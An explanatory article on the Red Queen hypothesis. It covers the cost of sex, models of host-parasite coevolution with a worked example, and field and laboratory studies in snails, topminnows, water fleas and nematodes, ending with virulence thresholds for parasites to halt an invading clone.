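# Parasites and the evolution of sex: the Red Queen hypothesis

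## Why sexual reproduction is a puzzle

The Red Queen hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why most animals and plants reproduce sexually, even though females that bred without males could multiply faster. According to the hypothesis, parasites evolve to infect whichever types of host are common, so a line of genetically identical offspring suffers more infection as it spreads. Sexual parents have offspring that differ genetically from them and from each other, and enough of these offspring escape infection to make up for the slower multiplication. "Parasite" here means anything that lives in or on a host and lowers its survival or reproduction, including worms, protozoa, bacteria and viruses.

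*Antagonistic Coevolution and Sex* (Lively 2009) defines sex more narrowly than everyday speech does, as genetic mixing between two individuals that produces offspring different from each other and from both parents. A gene can exist in several variants, or alleles, and most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from the mother and one from the father. When an animal makes an egg or sperm cell, it reshuffles the alleles it got from its parents into new combinations (recombination) and puts one copy of each gene into the cell. Fertilization joins an egg and a sperm to form a new genotype, the set of alleles an individual carries. In work on parasites, "genotype" usually refers only to the genes that affect infection.

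Some species can reproduce with only one parent. In parthenogenesis, females reproduce with no genetic contribution from a male, and one mother's descendants form a clone, a lineage of genetically identical individuals. In selfing, a plant or animal that makes both male and female sex cells fertilizes its own eggs. Selfing still involves recombination but, unlike outcrossing, brings in no genes from another individual.

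Darwin remarked of parthenogenesis in 1868 that "the wonder is that it should not oftener occur" (quoted in Lively 2024, *Through the Looking Glass*). It is uncommon. Most eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, have sex at least occasionally despite its costs (Otto 2009, *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex*).

### The cost of males

Biologists discussed the consequences of sex for a century after Darwin before they saw how serious a problem it posed. *On Recognising the Paradox of Sex* (2016) credits the latest round of discussion, which included John Maynard Smith and George Williams, with exposing a paradox that earlier writers had overlooked. Maynard Smith set out the paradox in 1971 and 1978 using simple arithmetic.

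In a sexual population of steady size, each female leaves on average one surviving son and one surviving daughter, replacing her mate and herself. If a mutation makes one female parthenogenetic and changes nothing else about her, she also leaves two surviving offspring, but both are daughters, and each of them has two daughters in turn. The asexual female therefore has four granddaughters, while the average sexual female has one through her daughter. The difference arises because half of the sexual females' offspring are sons, which pass on genes but do not give birth.

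Lively sets out the algebra. If one asexual female appears among *N* sexual individuals, of which a fraction *r* are female, her lineage's share of the population grows in one generation by a factor of

(1 + *N*) / (1 + *rN*),

which for large *N* is very nearly 1/*r*. With equal numbers of males and females, *r* is one half and the clone doubles. Maynard Smith called this doubling the twofold cost of sex. It depends on the sex ratio: if 80 percent of the sexual offspring were daughters, the clone would grow only 1.25-fold per generation, and in Lively's simulations it does take longer to win under those conditions.

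The argument also assumes that sexual and asexual females have equally many offspring and that these survive equally well, which Maynard Smith called "all else equal". In practice, either kind of female may leave more surviving offspring. A father that feeds or guards the young partly makes up for the resources used to produce him. This is why Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese (1990), in *Sexual reproduction as an adaptation to resist parasites (A Review)*, say that sex must provide a benefit of up to twofold in species whose males give little or no help.

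A clone doubles its share only while it is rare, since no share can exceed one. Lively's classroom example has 100 asexual females living beside 50 sexual males and 50 sexual females. If every female has two offspring, the next generation contains 200 asexuals and 100 sexuals, and the asexual share has gone from a half to two thirds. More generally, if asexuals make up a fraction *q* of the population, they contribute 2*q* parts to the next generation and the sexuals contribute 1 − *q*. The total is 1 + *q*, so the new asexual fraction is

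*q*′ = 2*q* / (1 + *q*).

Under this formula, the *ratio* of asexuals to sexuals doubles every generation, however common the asexuals already are. Starting from one asexual among a million sexuals, the two groups are about equal after twenty generations, and after forty only about one sexual remains for every million asexuals. Lively estimates from simulation that a clone founded by a single female would replace a sexual population of 1,000,000 in under 50 generations, and that the time rises only with the logarithm of population size. Being numerous therefore protects the sexuals very little, since a population a thousand times larger would last only about twenty generations more.

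Any explanation of sex must identify a benefit that acts within tens of generations, before a clone displaces its sexual competitors. Where the full twofold cost of sex applies, that benefit must also be large enough to offset the clone's twofold reproductive advantage. A varied population copes better when the climate shifts, but this benefit comes too late to explain why sex persists, because ice ages are many thousands of years apart.

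### Two other costs

Williams, who wrote in 1975 that evolutionary biology faced a crisis, was concerned with a different cost, which he called the cost of meiosis, after the cell division that halves the gene set in eggs and sperm. A mother is only half as closely related to an outcrossed offspring as to one she produces alone, because half of the outcrossed offspring's genes come from another parent.

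Williams's cost sounds like the cost of males in other words, and it is easy to add the two together by mistake. Lively separates them by what is competing with what. Williams's cost applies to an allele that causes selfing in a population of hermaphrodites, individuals that are both male and female. Such a population has no separate males. The selfing allele spreads because it gets into more offspring. A plant that fertilizes its own seeds gives each seed both half-sets of genes instead of one, and it may still pollinate its neighbours. R. A. Fisher had shown in 1941 that such an allele would take over unless inbred offspring were in very poor condition. The cost of males applies when a clone invades a population with separate sexes and the two groups no longer interbreed. Lively and David Lloyd showed algebraically in 1990 that the two costs are alternatives, so they do not combine into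 a fourfold cost.

Even if everyone outcrosses, sex has a further disadvantage, because recombination breaks up good combinations of alleles. Suppose that alleles *A* and *B* work well together, as do *a* and *b*, while the mixed pairs *Ab* and *aB* work badly. Selection will leave mostly good pairs among the surviving parents, and recombination will then produce some bad ones among their offspring. Richard Lewontin proved in 1971 that, at equilibrium, a population's average fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing) is highest with no recombination. Here alleles that raise the rate of recombination compete with alleles that lower it, and no clones are involved. So a theory could explain why clones fail to take over without explaining why chromosomes exchange as much material as they do. Lively thinks one answer might cover both but sees no guarantee of it.

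### Measuring the cost in snails

The twofold figure is a deduction, and the cost in real animals may differ. *The two‐fold cost of sex* (Gibson, Delph and Lively, 2017) cites a review of ten comparisons between asexual and sexual females. The asexual females matched the sexual ones in fertility or offspring survival in only five comparisons and did worse in the other five, which would reduce the cost of sex. Gibson and colleagues set out to measure the net cost in *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, a small freshwater snail from New Zealand in which sexual and asexual females live side by side.

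Each January from 2012 to 2015, they netted juvenile snails from Lake Alexandrina, on the South Island, and put 800 in each of six outdoor tanks. They left the tanks alone for most of a year, which was long enough for the juveniles to grow up and breed but too short for their offspring to do the same. Then they used a sieve to separate the parents from their much smaller offspring and counted the asexual snails in each group. Asexual snails of this species usually have three sets of chromosomes, while sexual ones have two, so measuring the DNA in their cell nuclei can tell them apart.

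The team took care to keep parasites from affecting the result. Juveniles seldom carry the worms that sterilize this snail, and the worms could not spread in the tanks because they need water birds to complete their life cycle. About 10 percent of the parents were infected on arrival, and the researchers excluded them from the calculation.

In one generation the asexual share rose 1.60-fold from a starting value of 29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.48 to 1.73. This looks like a good deal less than a doubling. But 29 percent is far from rare, and the formula above gives *q*′ = 0.58/1.29, or about 45 percent, for a full twofold cost. That is a 1.55-fold rise, well inside the measured range. Gibson and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, replacing the 2 with an unknown cost *c*:

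*q*′ = *cq* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*q*).

The best-fitting value of *c* for the 24 tanks was 2.14, with an interval of 1.81 to 2.55. That range includes a twofold cost (*c* = 2) but not the absence of a cost (*c* = 1). The true cost may be slightly more than twofold, since the average asexual brood in the tanks held 21 percent more embryos than the average sexual brood.

This number comes from one species in one lake, and the five unfavourable comparisons in the review are a reason not to apply it to other animals. At a twofold cost of sex, asexual snails that start at 29 percent of this population should exceed 99 percent in eight generations. Yet sexual snails made up 71 percent of the juveniles collected over the four years, and studies spanning two decades have kept finding them in the lake. Something in the lake must be holding the asexual snails back. The tank experiment cannot show what it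 is, because the setup removed parasites and probably also reduced predation and competition.

### Where the hypothesis and its name come from

The idea that disease favors rare individuals is older than the modern form of the puzzle. J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, proposed it in his 1949 essay "Disease and evolution", reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). He noted that when plant breeders select a wheat immune to the local strains of rust fungus, a new strain usually overcomes it within a few years. Small parasites evolve so much faster than their hosts that complete immunity is impossible, and the best an average species can do is "dodge its minute enemies by constantly producing new genotypes". An individual with an unusual biochemistry therefore has an advantage, because the prevailing diseases have adapted to the majority. Haldane's example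 of a genetically uniform crop was the Gros Michel banana, a single clone that growers had planted across the West Indies and that a root fungus was then attacking. The essay used this argument to explain why species stay variable and how new ones form, but did not offer it as a reason for sex.

Others made that connection in the 1970s. In 1975 the plant biologist Donald Levin proposed that pathogens and herbivores tracking their host plants favour recombination. Bryan Clarke used simple genetic models in 1976 to show that hosts and parasites can drive each other through lasting cycles in which alleles become common and then rare again. Levin had stressed new genotypes, but John Jaenike replied in a short 1978 paper that sex is useful because it produces *rare* ones. These may be old genotypes that are no longer common, so in his view sex can remain useful without producing new ones.

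In *Sex versus non-sex versus parasite*, W. D. Hamilton (1980) suggested that pressure from short-lived, fast-evolving parasites might be general enough to explain sex wherever it exists. Hamilton's explanation requires parasites to harm some host genotypes more than others. If a parasite hurt every host equally, varied offspring would have no advantage against it.

The name "Red Queen" comes from separate work on extinction. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen of the University of Chicago published "A New Evolutionary Law", which drew on the geological lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. The law was that a group's chance of going extinct does not depend on how long it has already existed, although older groups might be expected to be better adapted and so safer. Van Valen argued that a species keeps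 losing its gains because the competitors, predators and parasites around it are also evolving. He took the image from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

Graham Bell borrowed the phrase in 1982, in *The Masterpiece of Nature*, to describe the rise and fall of host and parasite genotypes within a single population, and the advantage this may give to sex. The science blogger rpg (2010), in *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*, understates the difference by calling the later use "something a bit different". Van Valen's claim concerns the extinction of whole species and rests on fossils, whereas Bell's concerns competition between ways of reproducing, in which a clone could win within a few dozen generations. In work on sex, the phrase now nearly always has Bell's meaning. Biologists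 often distinguish the cycles themselves (Red Queen dynamics) from the claim that they maintain sex (the Red Queen hypothesis), since the cycles could occur in a population without maintaining sex.

Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, used a simple evolutionary game among three species to argue that all three adapt continuously in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. This is a problem for Van Valen's idea that species must keep adapting just to hold their place, but it leaves open whether parasites can stop a clone from replacing its sexual relatives.

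## How parasites make it costly to be common

The Red Queen hypothesis depends on negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type survives and reproduces less well as its share of the population rises.

In *The Ecological Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Through the Looking Glass*, Lively traces the disadvantage of being common to competition among parasite strains. Each strain can infect some host genotypes and not others. If hosts and parasites meet at random, the strain that can infect the most common genotype meets suitable hosts more often than other strains do. That strain leaves more descendants, and before long most parasites belong to it. Hosts of the common genotype then run a high risk of infection, while most of the parasites that a rare host meets cannot infect it. Parasites therefore select against common genotypes rather than against cloning itself. A rare clone escapes infection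 just as a rare sexual genotype does, and a clone that parasites have made rare can start to spread again.

### A worked example

The simplest case has two host types, A and B, which breed true, and two parasite types, also called A and B. Parasite A can infect only host A, and parasite B only host B. This pattern, in which a parasite infects only hosts whose genotype it matches, is called matching-alleles infection. *Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size* compares it to the game of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ.

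Suppose that each host meets one parasite, at random. If the two match, the host becomes infected and loses half its offspring, a virulence of 0.5. A parasite that meets a matching host reproduces, and one that meets the wrong host dies without offspring. Write *h* for the share of hosts that are type A, *p* for the share of parasites that are type A, and *v* for virulence. The shares in the next generation are

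*h*′ = *h*(1 − *vp*) / [*h*(1 − *vp*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *v*(1 − *p*))]

*p*′ = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)]

These are a special case of the equations that Engelstädter used in *Host-Parasite Coevolutionary Dynamics with Generalized Success/Failure Infection Genetics* (2015) to compare many possible patterns of infection.

A hosts start at a share of 0.80 and B hosts at 0.20, and the two parasite types start at 0.50 each. Each host meets one parasite, so the fraction of A hosts infected equals *p*, the share of A parasites. At first, half of the A hosts and half of the B hosts are infected, so being common is no disadvantage and the share of A hosts stays at 0.80. But four in five A parasites meet a matching host, compared with one in five B parasites, so *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.80. In the next generation, an A host has on average 1 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60 times as many offspring as a healthy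 host, and a B host has 1 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90 times as many. The share of A hosts therefore falls to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.18), or 0.73.

| Generation | A hosts as a share of all hosts | Fraction of A hosts infected | Fraction of B hosts infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
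| 6 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

By generation 4, A hosts are in the minority, yet 98 percent of them catch the parasite, against 2 percent of B hosts, because the parasites descend from ones that bred when A hosts were more numerous. In the equations, A parasites increase as long as A hosts make up more than half of the hosts, and A hosts decrease as long as A parasites make up more than half of the parasites. So A parasites keep increasing until generation 4, when A hosts have dropped below half, and A hosts keep decreasing until generation 8, when A parasites have dropped below half. A hosts, now down to 7 percent, are then the less infected type and start to recover, while B hosts decline.

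The delay makes the idea harder to test in the field. A biologist who sampled these hosts in generation 4 would find more infection in the rarer type and could wrongly conclude that rarity gives no protection.

If the calculation continues, A hosts climb to 0.98 in generation 18, well above their starting share. As they climb, A parasites fall below two in 10,000. In a real, finite population, a type that rare could easily die out, which would end the cycle. Engelstädter finds the same widening swings whenever clonal hosts cycle in this kind of model, but notes that Seger showed in 1988 that even very rare mutation can keep the cycles going by reintroducing lost types.

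### Arms races, heterozygotes and mixed populations

Hosts and parasites can also coevolve without any advantage to being rare. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three modes of Red Queen dynamics. In the fluctuating mode, a few genes determine whether parasite and host match, and genotypes rise and fall in frequency as they do in the worked example.

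In the escalatory mode, the ordinary arms race, the outcome depends on which side has more of a trait, such as the thickness of a camellia's fruit wall or the length of the snout of the weevil that attacks it. A thicker wall protects a camellia whether its neighbours have thick walls or thin ones, so the better type replaces the worse. An arms race can still run in cycles if extreme traits are such a burden that both sides later lose them. In the chase mode, the victim can change in many directions and the attacker evolves to follow it, as crossbills may do with the cones of lodgepole pines. Chases make populations differ from each other but use up the variation within each one.

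The usual argument for sex relies on the fluctuating mode, because only that mode preserves old genotypes and favours whichever of them is currently rare. A pair of species can switch modes, however. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and a virus that began with an arms race in the laboratory and later moved to fluctuating dynamics, apparently because more resistance would have reduced the bacterium's fitness too much. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, their dynamics fluctuated from the beginning.

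Heterozygote advantage is another way for parasites to preserve variety. A heterozygote carries two different alleles of a gene, and it may resist more kinds of parasite than an individual with two copies of the same allele. Its advantage comes from having both alleles, however common that combination is. In Engelstädter's model of heterozygotes that resisted both parasites, allele frequencies kept cycling only if a parasite that failed to infect lost more than four fifths of its reproduction. Otherwise, they settled at a steady balance. Researchers disagree about how much heterozygote advantage contributes to the variety of immune genes in vertebrates.

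This heterozygote advantage also doesn't protect a sexual population against a clone. When two heterozygotes mate, on average half of their offspring are not heterozygotes, whereas a clone founded by one heterozygote passes both alleles to every daughter. Engelstädter points out that a clone resistant to both parasites would take over.

Disease also tends to spread more slowly through any mixed population, a separate effect that is easily mistaken for a benefit of rarity. Suppose a single parasite strain infects A plants and never B plants. If a farmer mixes B plants into a field of A plants, more of the parasite's spores land where they cannot grow, so the epidemic slows and the remaining A plants stay healthier. The parasite does not have to evolve for this to happen, and the common type benefits too. B plants would resist this strain just as well if they filled the whole field, whereas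 B hosts in the worked example lose their protection soon after they become common.

### Matching alleles and gene-for-gene infection

The cycles in the example depend on the rule that no parasite can infect every host. Something like this rule may hold in animals because of how they tell their own tissue from foreign tissue. In *Self- / Non-Self-Recognition and Local Adaptation*, Lively traces the idea to work on sea squirts, marine animals that grow in colonies. Hidemiti Oka's experiments, published in 1970, suggested that two colonies fuse only if they share at least one allele of a recognition gene that has many variants. A year later, the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed that a similar system could defend against parasites. A host would kill anything that didn't match its own tissue, so only parasites with matching molecules could survive, and those that matched the most common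 hosts would do best.

Many plant diseases follow a different rule, called gene-for-gene infection. A plant with a resistance allele detects and blocks parasites that carry a particular allele. Parasites without that allele escape detection and can infect every host. (Plant pathologists call this ability "virulence", a term that can also mean the harm done to an infected host.) Thrall, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Epidemiological and Evolutionary Outcomes in Gene-for-Gene and Matching Allele Models*, trace the model to Flor's early work on flax and its rust fungus. They describe the two rules as opposites because genetic recognition stops an infection under gene-for-gene and permits it under matching alleles. For matching alleles, they have in mind a parasite that needs a specific host molecule to infect, which would give the same pattern of matches as Burnet's mimicry.

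Under gene-for-gene infection, cycles depend on how much resistance and the ability to infect every host reduce reproduction. In a variation on the worked example, a share *r* of the hosts is resistant, the ordinary parasite infects only the others, and a universal parasite infects all hosts but leaves a fraction *c* fewer offspring. The ordinary parasite succeeds in proportion to 1 − *r* and the universal one in proportion to 1 − *c*, so the universal parasite increases whenever *r* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0, it increases as long as any resistant hosts remain. Eventually it is the only parasite left, resistance is useless and there are no cycles. If *c* is 0.2, it increases only while more than a fifth of the hosts are resistant. If resistance also reduces the number of offspring hosts leave, resistant hosts decline once universal parasites are common, the ordinary parasite then returns,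 and the sequence can repeat.

Belyi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Host–virus interactions dominate fitness and conceal additive genetic variation*, simulated this situation for fruit flies and the sigma virus, which passes from parent to offspring in eggs and sperm. With costs on both sides, the simulations most commonly produced cycles, some lasting and some dying down to a stable mixture. Without a cost of resistance, the resistance allele spread only partway, stalling once the virus type that escapes it had replaced the other type. Across most of the values tested, either the flies or the virus lost their variation and coevolution stopped, although the values that produced cycles overlapped with those measured in wild flies. Something close to a one-way replacement has happened in nature in France and Germany, where a virus type that overcomes one resistance allele largely displaced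 the older type over about a decade.

The team then put ten virus strains into nine fly lines, in all 90 combinations. Transmission, the amount of virus and the harm to the fly depended overwhelmingly on which strain was paired with which line, and no strain or line did best in every pairing. So the specific pairing can matter greatly even in a species with known genes for general resistance.

Engelstädter gives the exact conditions for cycles with clonal hosts and two parasites. Some hosts must be susceptible only to the first parasite and others only to the second, and no host may resist both. Cycles are harder to predict in sexual hosts. With two host genes involved in infection, there are 17,676 possible patterns of which parasites can infect which hosts, and 1,090 of them, about 6 percent, gave lasting cycles in simulations with freely recombining hosts. That percentage is a poor guide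 to how common cycles are in nature, since real species probably use a small and special subset of the patterns.

The patterns that cycle in sexual hosts overlap little with those that cycle in clonal hosts, which is a more awkward result for the Red Queen hypothesis. Engelstädter raises the possibility that cycles in a clonal population could favour sex, and that the spread of sex could then stop the cycles. But Engelstädter also cites earlier models in which a small departure from pure gene-for-gene infection was enough to produce cycles without any costs.

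### Topminnows in Mexican rock pools

If parasites evolve to infect common genotypes, a common clone should usually carry more parasites than the sexual animals living alongside it, because no single genotype in a varied sexual population is as common as the clone. Lively, Craddock and Vrijenhoek (1990), in *Red Queen hypothesis supported by parasitism in sexual and clonal fish*, tested this in topminnows, small fish from a stream in Sonora, Mexico. The sexual species *Poeciliopsis monacha* lives there with two all-female clones that arose when it crossed with a related species. Flatworm larvae burrow into the fish and form visible cysts, known as black spot. Larger fish have had longer to collect cysts, so the researchers compared how steeply the number of cysts rose with body length in the sexual and clonal fish.

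Log Pool contained sexual fish and clone I, and the clone accumulated cysts faster in both years sampled, 1978 and 1985. In Sandal Pool, where both clones lived, clone I had no more cysts for its size than the sexual fish did, which suggests that it was not inherently more vulnerable to infection. The heavily infected fish there belonged to clone II, the more common of the two clones.

Heart Pool seemed at first to be an exception, because in 1983 its sexual fish had more parasites than clone I, although the clone was more common. The pool had dried out in a drought in 1976, and the few sexual fish that recolonized it had left inbred descendants with very little genetic variety. In 1983 Vrijenhoek added sexual females from a nearby population to increase that variety. Two years later the clone was more heavily infected than the sexual fish. Infection had also become twice as variable among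 the sexual fish as in the clone, as it was in Log Pool. This is consistent with the sexual fish having varied resistance genes.

The reversal has two possible causes. Inbred animals are often in poor condition, and these fish already showed a decline in other traits related to fitness. Outside females would both bring new resistance genotypes and relieve the effects of inbreeding, so the transplant cannot separate the two. The comparison between clones in Sandal Pool avoids this problem, but it comes from one pool in one year. In *Gynogenetic Fish* (2024), Lively mentions that in 1996 Steve Weeks failed to find some of the effects in other samples, and suggests that those samples were too small to detect them.

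The clonal fish need sperm from sexual males to start their eggs developing, even though the eggs normally discard the male's genes. A clone that eliminated the sexual fish would therefore eliminate itself. The 1990 paper did not present parasites as the reason sex persists in these fish, but it supports an assumption of the hypothesis, that common clones attract more infection. Biologists have also looked for this pattern in the clones of New Zealand snails.

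### Parasites revived from pond mud

The topminnow samples could not show parasites evolving, because every fish met only the parasites of its own time. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) exposed hosts to parasites from different years. They studied the water flea *Daphnia magna*, which leaves dormant eggs in the mud at the bottom of ponds, and its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa*, which leaves spores there. They took two cores from a pond in Heverlee, Belgium, and cut them into two-centimetre layers, each covering about two to four years. They then hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below ("past"), the same layer and the layer above ("future").

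On average, contemporary parasites infected 65 percent of the hosts, past parasites 55 percent and future parasites 57 percent. The lower rate for future parasites suggests that they had adapted to newer hosts and lost some ability to infect the old ones. In an arms race, with each generation of parasites better than the last, future parasites should have infected the largest share.

Strictly, a cycle with a time lag predicts that parasites from slightly later than the host should be the most infectious. In the worked example, parasites from generation 1 infect 68 percent of the hosts living alongside them, while parasites from generation 3 would infect 79 percent of the same hosts and those from generation 9 only 22 percent. Decaestecker and colleagues saw a similar peak in the near future when they simulated matching-alleles infection. But one layer of mud may hold 10 to 20 generations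 of *Daphnia*, and when they averaged the simulation over several generations, the peak moved to the present. With still more averaging, the pattern faded. The shift to the present fits the data, but the effect of averaging also means that a study with thinner or thicker layers could miss real cycles.

The effect is not large. In the first core, where the team had three parasite isolates per layer, contemporary parasites outperformed past ones at six of seven depths and future ones at all seven. In the second core, with a single isolate per layer, they did so at only four of six depths in each comparison, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The same pair of species can evidently fluctuate in one trait while escalating in another. Over the years, the parasites steadily produced more spores and reduced their hosts' reproduction further, but their ability to infect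 showed no trend.

*Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic* (2025) describes cycles that biologists can observe in living *Daphnia* (water fleas) as they happen. Each season, an epidemic reduces the number of *Daphnia* with a gene variant that makes them susceptible to one *Pasteuria* strain. Each spring, the variant is back at intermediate frequency as *Daphnia* hatch from resting eggs. It is unclear why the variant recovers, so these may not be typical Red Queen cycles.

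### Whether the pairings survive a change of temperature

In the models, a parasite that can infect a given host this year can still do so next year. If warm weather changes which parasites infect which hosts, a rare genotype might be safe in one season and exposed in the next, and selection could change direction before parasites had adapted to the common type. Ramirez and Gibson (2026), in *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction*, tested this with *Meloidogyne arenaria* (a nematode worm that attacks peanut roots) and a bacterium related to the *Daphnia* parasite. The bacterium's spores must stick to the worm's skin before they can infect it, and whether they stick depends on the genotypes of both the worm and the bacterium.

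The worm reproduces asexually, so each of the six host lines, bred from a single egg mass, was in effect a clone. The parasites came from soil around infected peanut plants in five fields. Ramirez and Gibson shook worms from each line in water with parasites from each field for 48 hours at 25, 30 and 35°C, then checked 7,620 worms for spores.

At 25 and 35°C, the fraction of worms with spores attached depended on the pairing of host line and parasite source. At 30°C, the evidence for this fell just short of statistical significance. When all three temperatures were analysed together, no pairing effect was consistent across them. Of the variation in pairing effects due to temperature, 42 percent came from pairings mattering more at some temperatures than at others, and 58 percent came from changes in how the pairings ranked. Changes in ranking are the more serious threat to the hypothesis,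 because they can reverse the direction of selection. Still, the rankings at different temperatures were moderately similar, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.56, where 1 means an identical order.

Two earlier teams had found no such effect of temperature in *Daphnia* and *Pasteuria ramosa*. Their experiments used single parasite clones or isolates and included pairings in which infection or attachment never occurred at any temperature tested. In the nematode experiment every pairing allowed some attachment, perhaps because a soil sample can contain several parasite genotypes. Ramirez and Gibson therefore suggest that the environment can change how likely a parasite is to attach to or infect a partially compatible host, but cannot make a fully resistant host susceptible. If so, weather would alter the strength of selection more than its direction. They expect the temperature effect to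 disappear if their experiment is repeated with single parasite isolates and some fully resistant hosts.

Another complication outdoors, besides temperature, is that a host usually has more than one parasite. In *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen*, Auld, Hall and Duffy (2012) found that *Pasteuria* in a North American water flea had the strong specificity and high virulence that Red Queen dynamics require. But a yeast infected the same animals more often, and host genotypes that resisted one parasite were no more likely to resist the other. Selection by the yeast could therefore make a genotype common or rare regardless of how well *Pasteuria* had adapted to it.

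## When parasites can stop a clone from replacing a sexual population

Parasites that adapt to common genotypes will slow the spread of a clone, but a clone that multiplies twice as fast as its sexual competitors can lose many offspring and still gain on them. Whether parasites can stop the clone depends on how much more often its members are infected than sexual individuals are, and on how much harm an infection does. Here, the sexual population competes with an asexual lineage that cannot interbreed with it. Whether parasites favour alleles for more sex or recombination within an interbreeding population is a separate question.

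### How harmful the parasites must be

Write *Ic* for the infected fraction of the clones, *Is* for the infected fraction of the sexuals and *v* for virulence, the share of its reproduction that an infected host loses. A healthy asexual female has two daughters for every one that a healthy sexual female has. Relative to a healthy sexual female, the average clone therefore leaves 2(1 − *vIc*) daughters and the average sexual female leaves 1 − *vIs*. The sexuals gain ground in that generation if

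1 − *vIs* > 2(1 − *vIc*),

which rearranges to

*v* > 1 / (2*Ic* − *Is*).

If 90 percent of the clones and 20 percent of the sexuals carry the parasite, the threshold virulence is 1/(1.8 − 0.2), or 0.625. With a virulence of 0.7, clones leave an average of 0.74 daughters and sexual females 0.86, so the sexuals become a larger share of the population. With a virulence of 0.5, clones leave 1.10 and sexual females 0.90, so the clone keeps spreading even though 90 percent of its members are infected.

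| Clones infected | Sexuals infected | Virulence must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.625 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.83 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 70% | 40% | 1.00 (impossible) |
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 (impossible) |

Under the full twofold cost, a parasite that reduces its host's reproduction by less than half can never give the sexuals an advantage. Even a deadly parasite can't do so if it infects no more than half of the clones, because the healthy half would have as many daughters as an uninfected sexual population the size of the whole clonal population. A parasite that infects nearly everyone is also little help, because sexual offspring then gain too little from being different.

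The condition is easier to meet when the cost of sex is smaller. If asexual females multiply *c* times as fast instead of twice as fast, the threshold becomes (*c* − 1)/(*cIc* − *Is*). With the same infection rates of 90 and 20 percent, it falls to 0.43 for a cost of 1.5 and rises to 0.66 for the cost of 2.14 measured in the Lake Alexandrina snails.

### Simulated invasions

The formula covers a single generation and takes the infection rates as given. In a real invasion, those rates change as the clone spreads and the parasites adapt to it, so biologists have mostly studied the whole process with computer simulations.

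Lively simulated a genetically varied sexual population and, in generation 1,000, introduced one asexual genotype by mutation. In a run without parasites, the clone quickly eliminated the sexuals. It also reached a larger population than they had, because asexual females can replace themselves on fewer resources.

In the runs with parasites, infected females had one offspring and uninfected females three, a virulence of two thirds. By the formula above, at that virulence and with a fifth of the sexuals infected, the sexuals gain only while more than 85 percent of the clones are infected. Infection reached such levels in the simulations. In one run the clone spread at first and reduced the number of sexuals, but the parasites soon adapted to it. The clone died out, and the sexual population returned to its earlier size. In another run with the same offspring numbers, the clone fell to a low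 frequency but survived, then rose and fell without replacing the sexuals.

During such a cycle, parasites favour sex only part of the time. *The Ecological Hypotheses* includes a similar simulation in which, once the clone had become rare, its members were less infected than the sexuals. Selection then worked against sex until the clone was common again, so while the clone was rare it could go extinct only by chance.

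The parasites must also adapt within the few dozen generations that a clone needs to take over. The simulations in *The maintenance of sex* made this harder by starting each clone from one of the sexual mothers best adapted to the current parasites. When the parasites adapted too slowly, the clone spread rapidly and suffered little harm.

### Most parasites are milder than this

In 1983 Robert May and Roy Anderson published one of the first mathematical studies of the hypothesis and concluded that it could work only if parasites killed their hosts. In *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, another chapter of *Through the Looking Glass*, Lively recalls that this result made the hypothesis look too narrow to explain sex in general, and that he began his work in New Zealand biased against it.

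May and Anderson's model had only one resistance gene, with two alleles, and the asexual population started with all three possible genotypes. The clones were therefore as varied as the sexuals, which removed much of the difference in infection that sex is supposed to provide. If clones and sexuals are equally infected, the threshold above becomes 1/*I*, where *I* is the fraction infected in each group, and no virulence can exceed it.

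In later simulations by Steve Howard and Lively, the sexuals competed against a clone with a single genotype. Even then, sex was secure only when parasites were both extremely virulent and very easily transmitted. When virulence and transmission were high but below the maximum, sexuals and asexuals coexisted, and when either was low, the asexuals took over. Moderately virulent parasites were enough only when the simulation also let harmful mutations build up in the clone.

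Another way around the problem is that a parasite's virulence may vary. Gibson, Stoy and Lively (2018), in *Bloody‐minded parasites and sex*, modelled parasites whose virulence changed over time and found that sex could persist at a lower average virulence than it needs when virulence is constant. Stoy and Gibson (2018) explain in *Bloody-Minded Parasites and Sex*, their summary for general readers, that heavy infection does a clone little damage in mild periods. When virulence rises, the clone's numbers crash, while the sexual population loses much less because fewer of its members are infected.

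Average virulence is misleading because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Suppose that 90 percent of clones and 20 percent of sexuals are infected in every generation. At a constant virulence of 0.6, just under the threshold, the ratio of clones to sexuals grows by about 5 percent per generation. If virulence instead alternates between 0.2 and 1, the average is the same, but the ratio rises 1.71-fold in a mild generation and falls to a quarter of its previous value in a severe one. After two generations, it is 0.43 of its starting value. One severe generation in three would still stop the clone from spreading, at an average virulence of only 0.47, but one in four would not.

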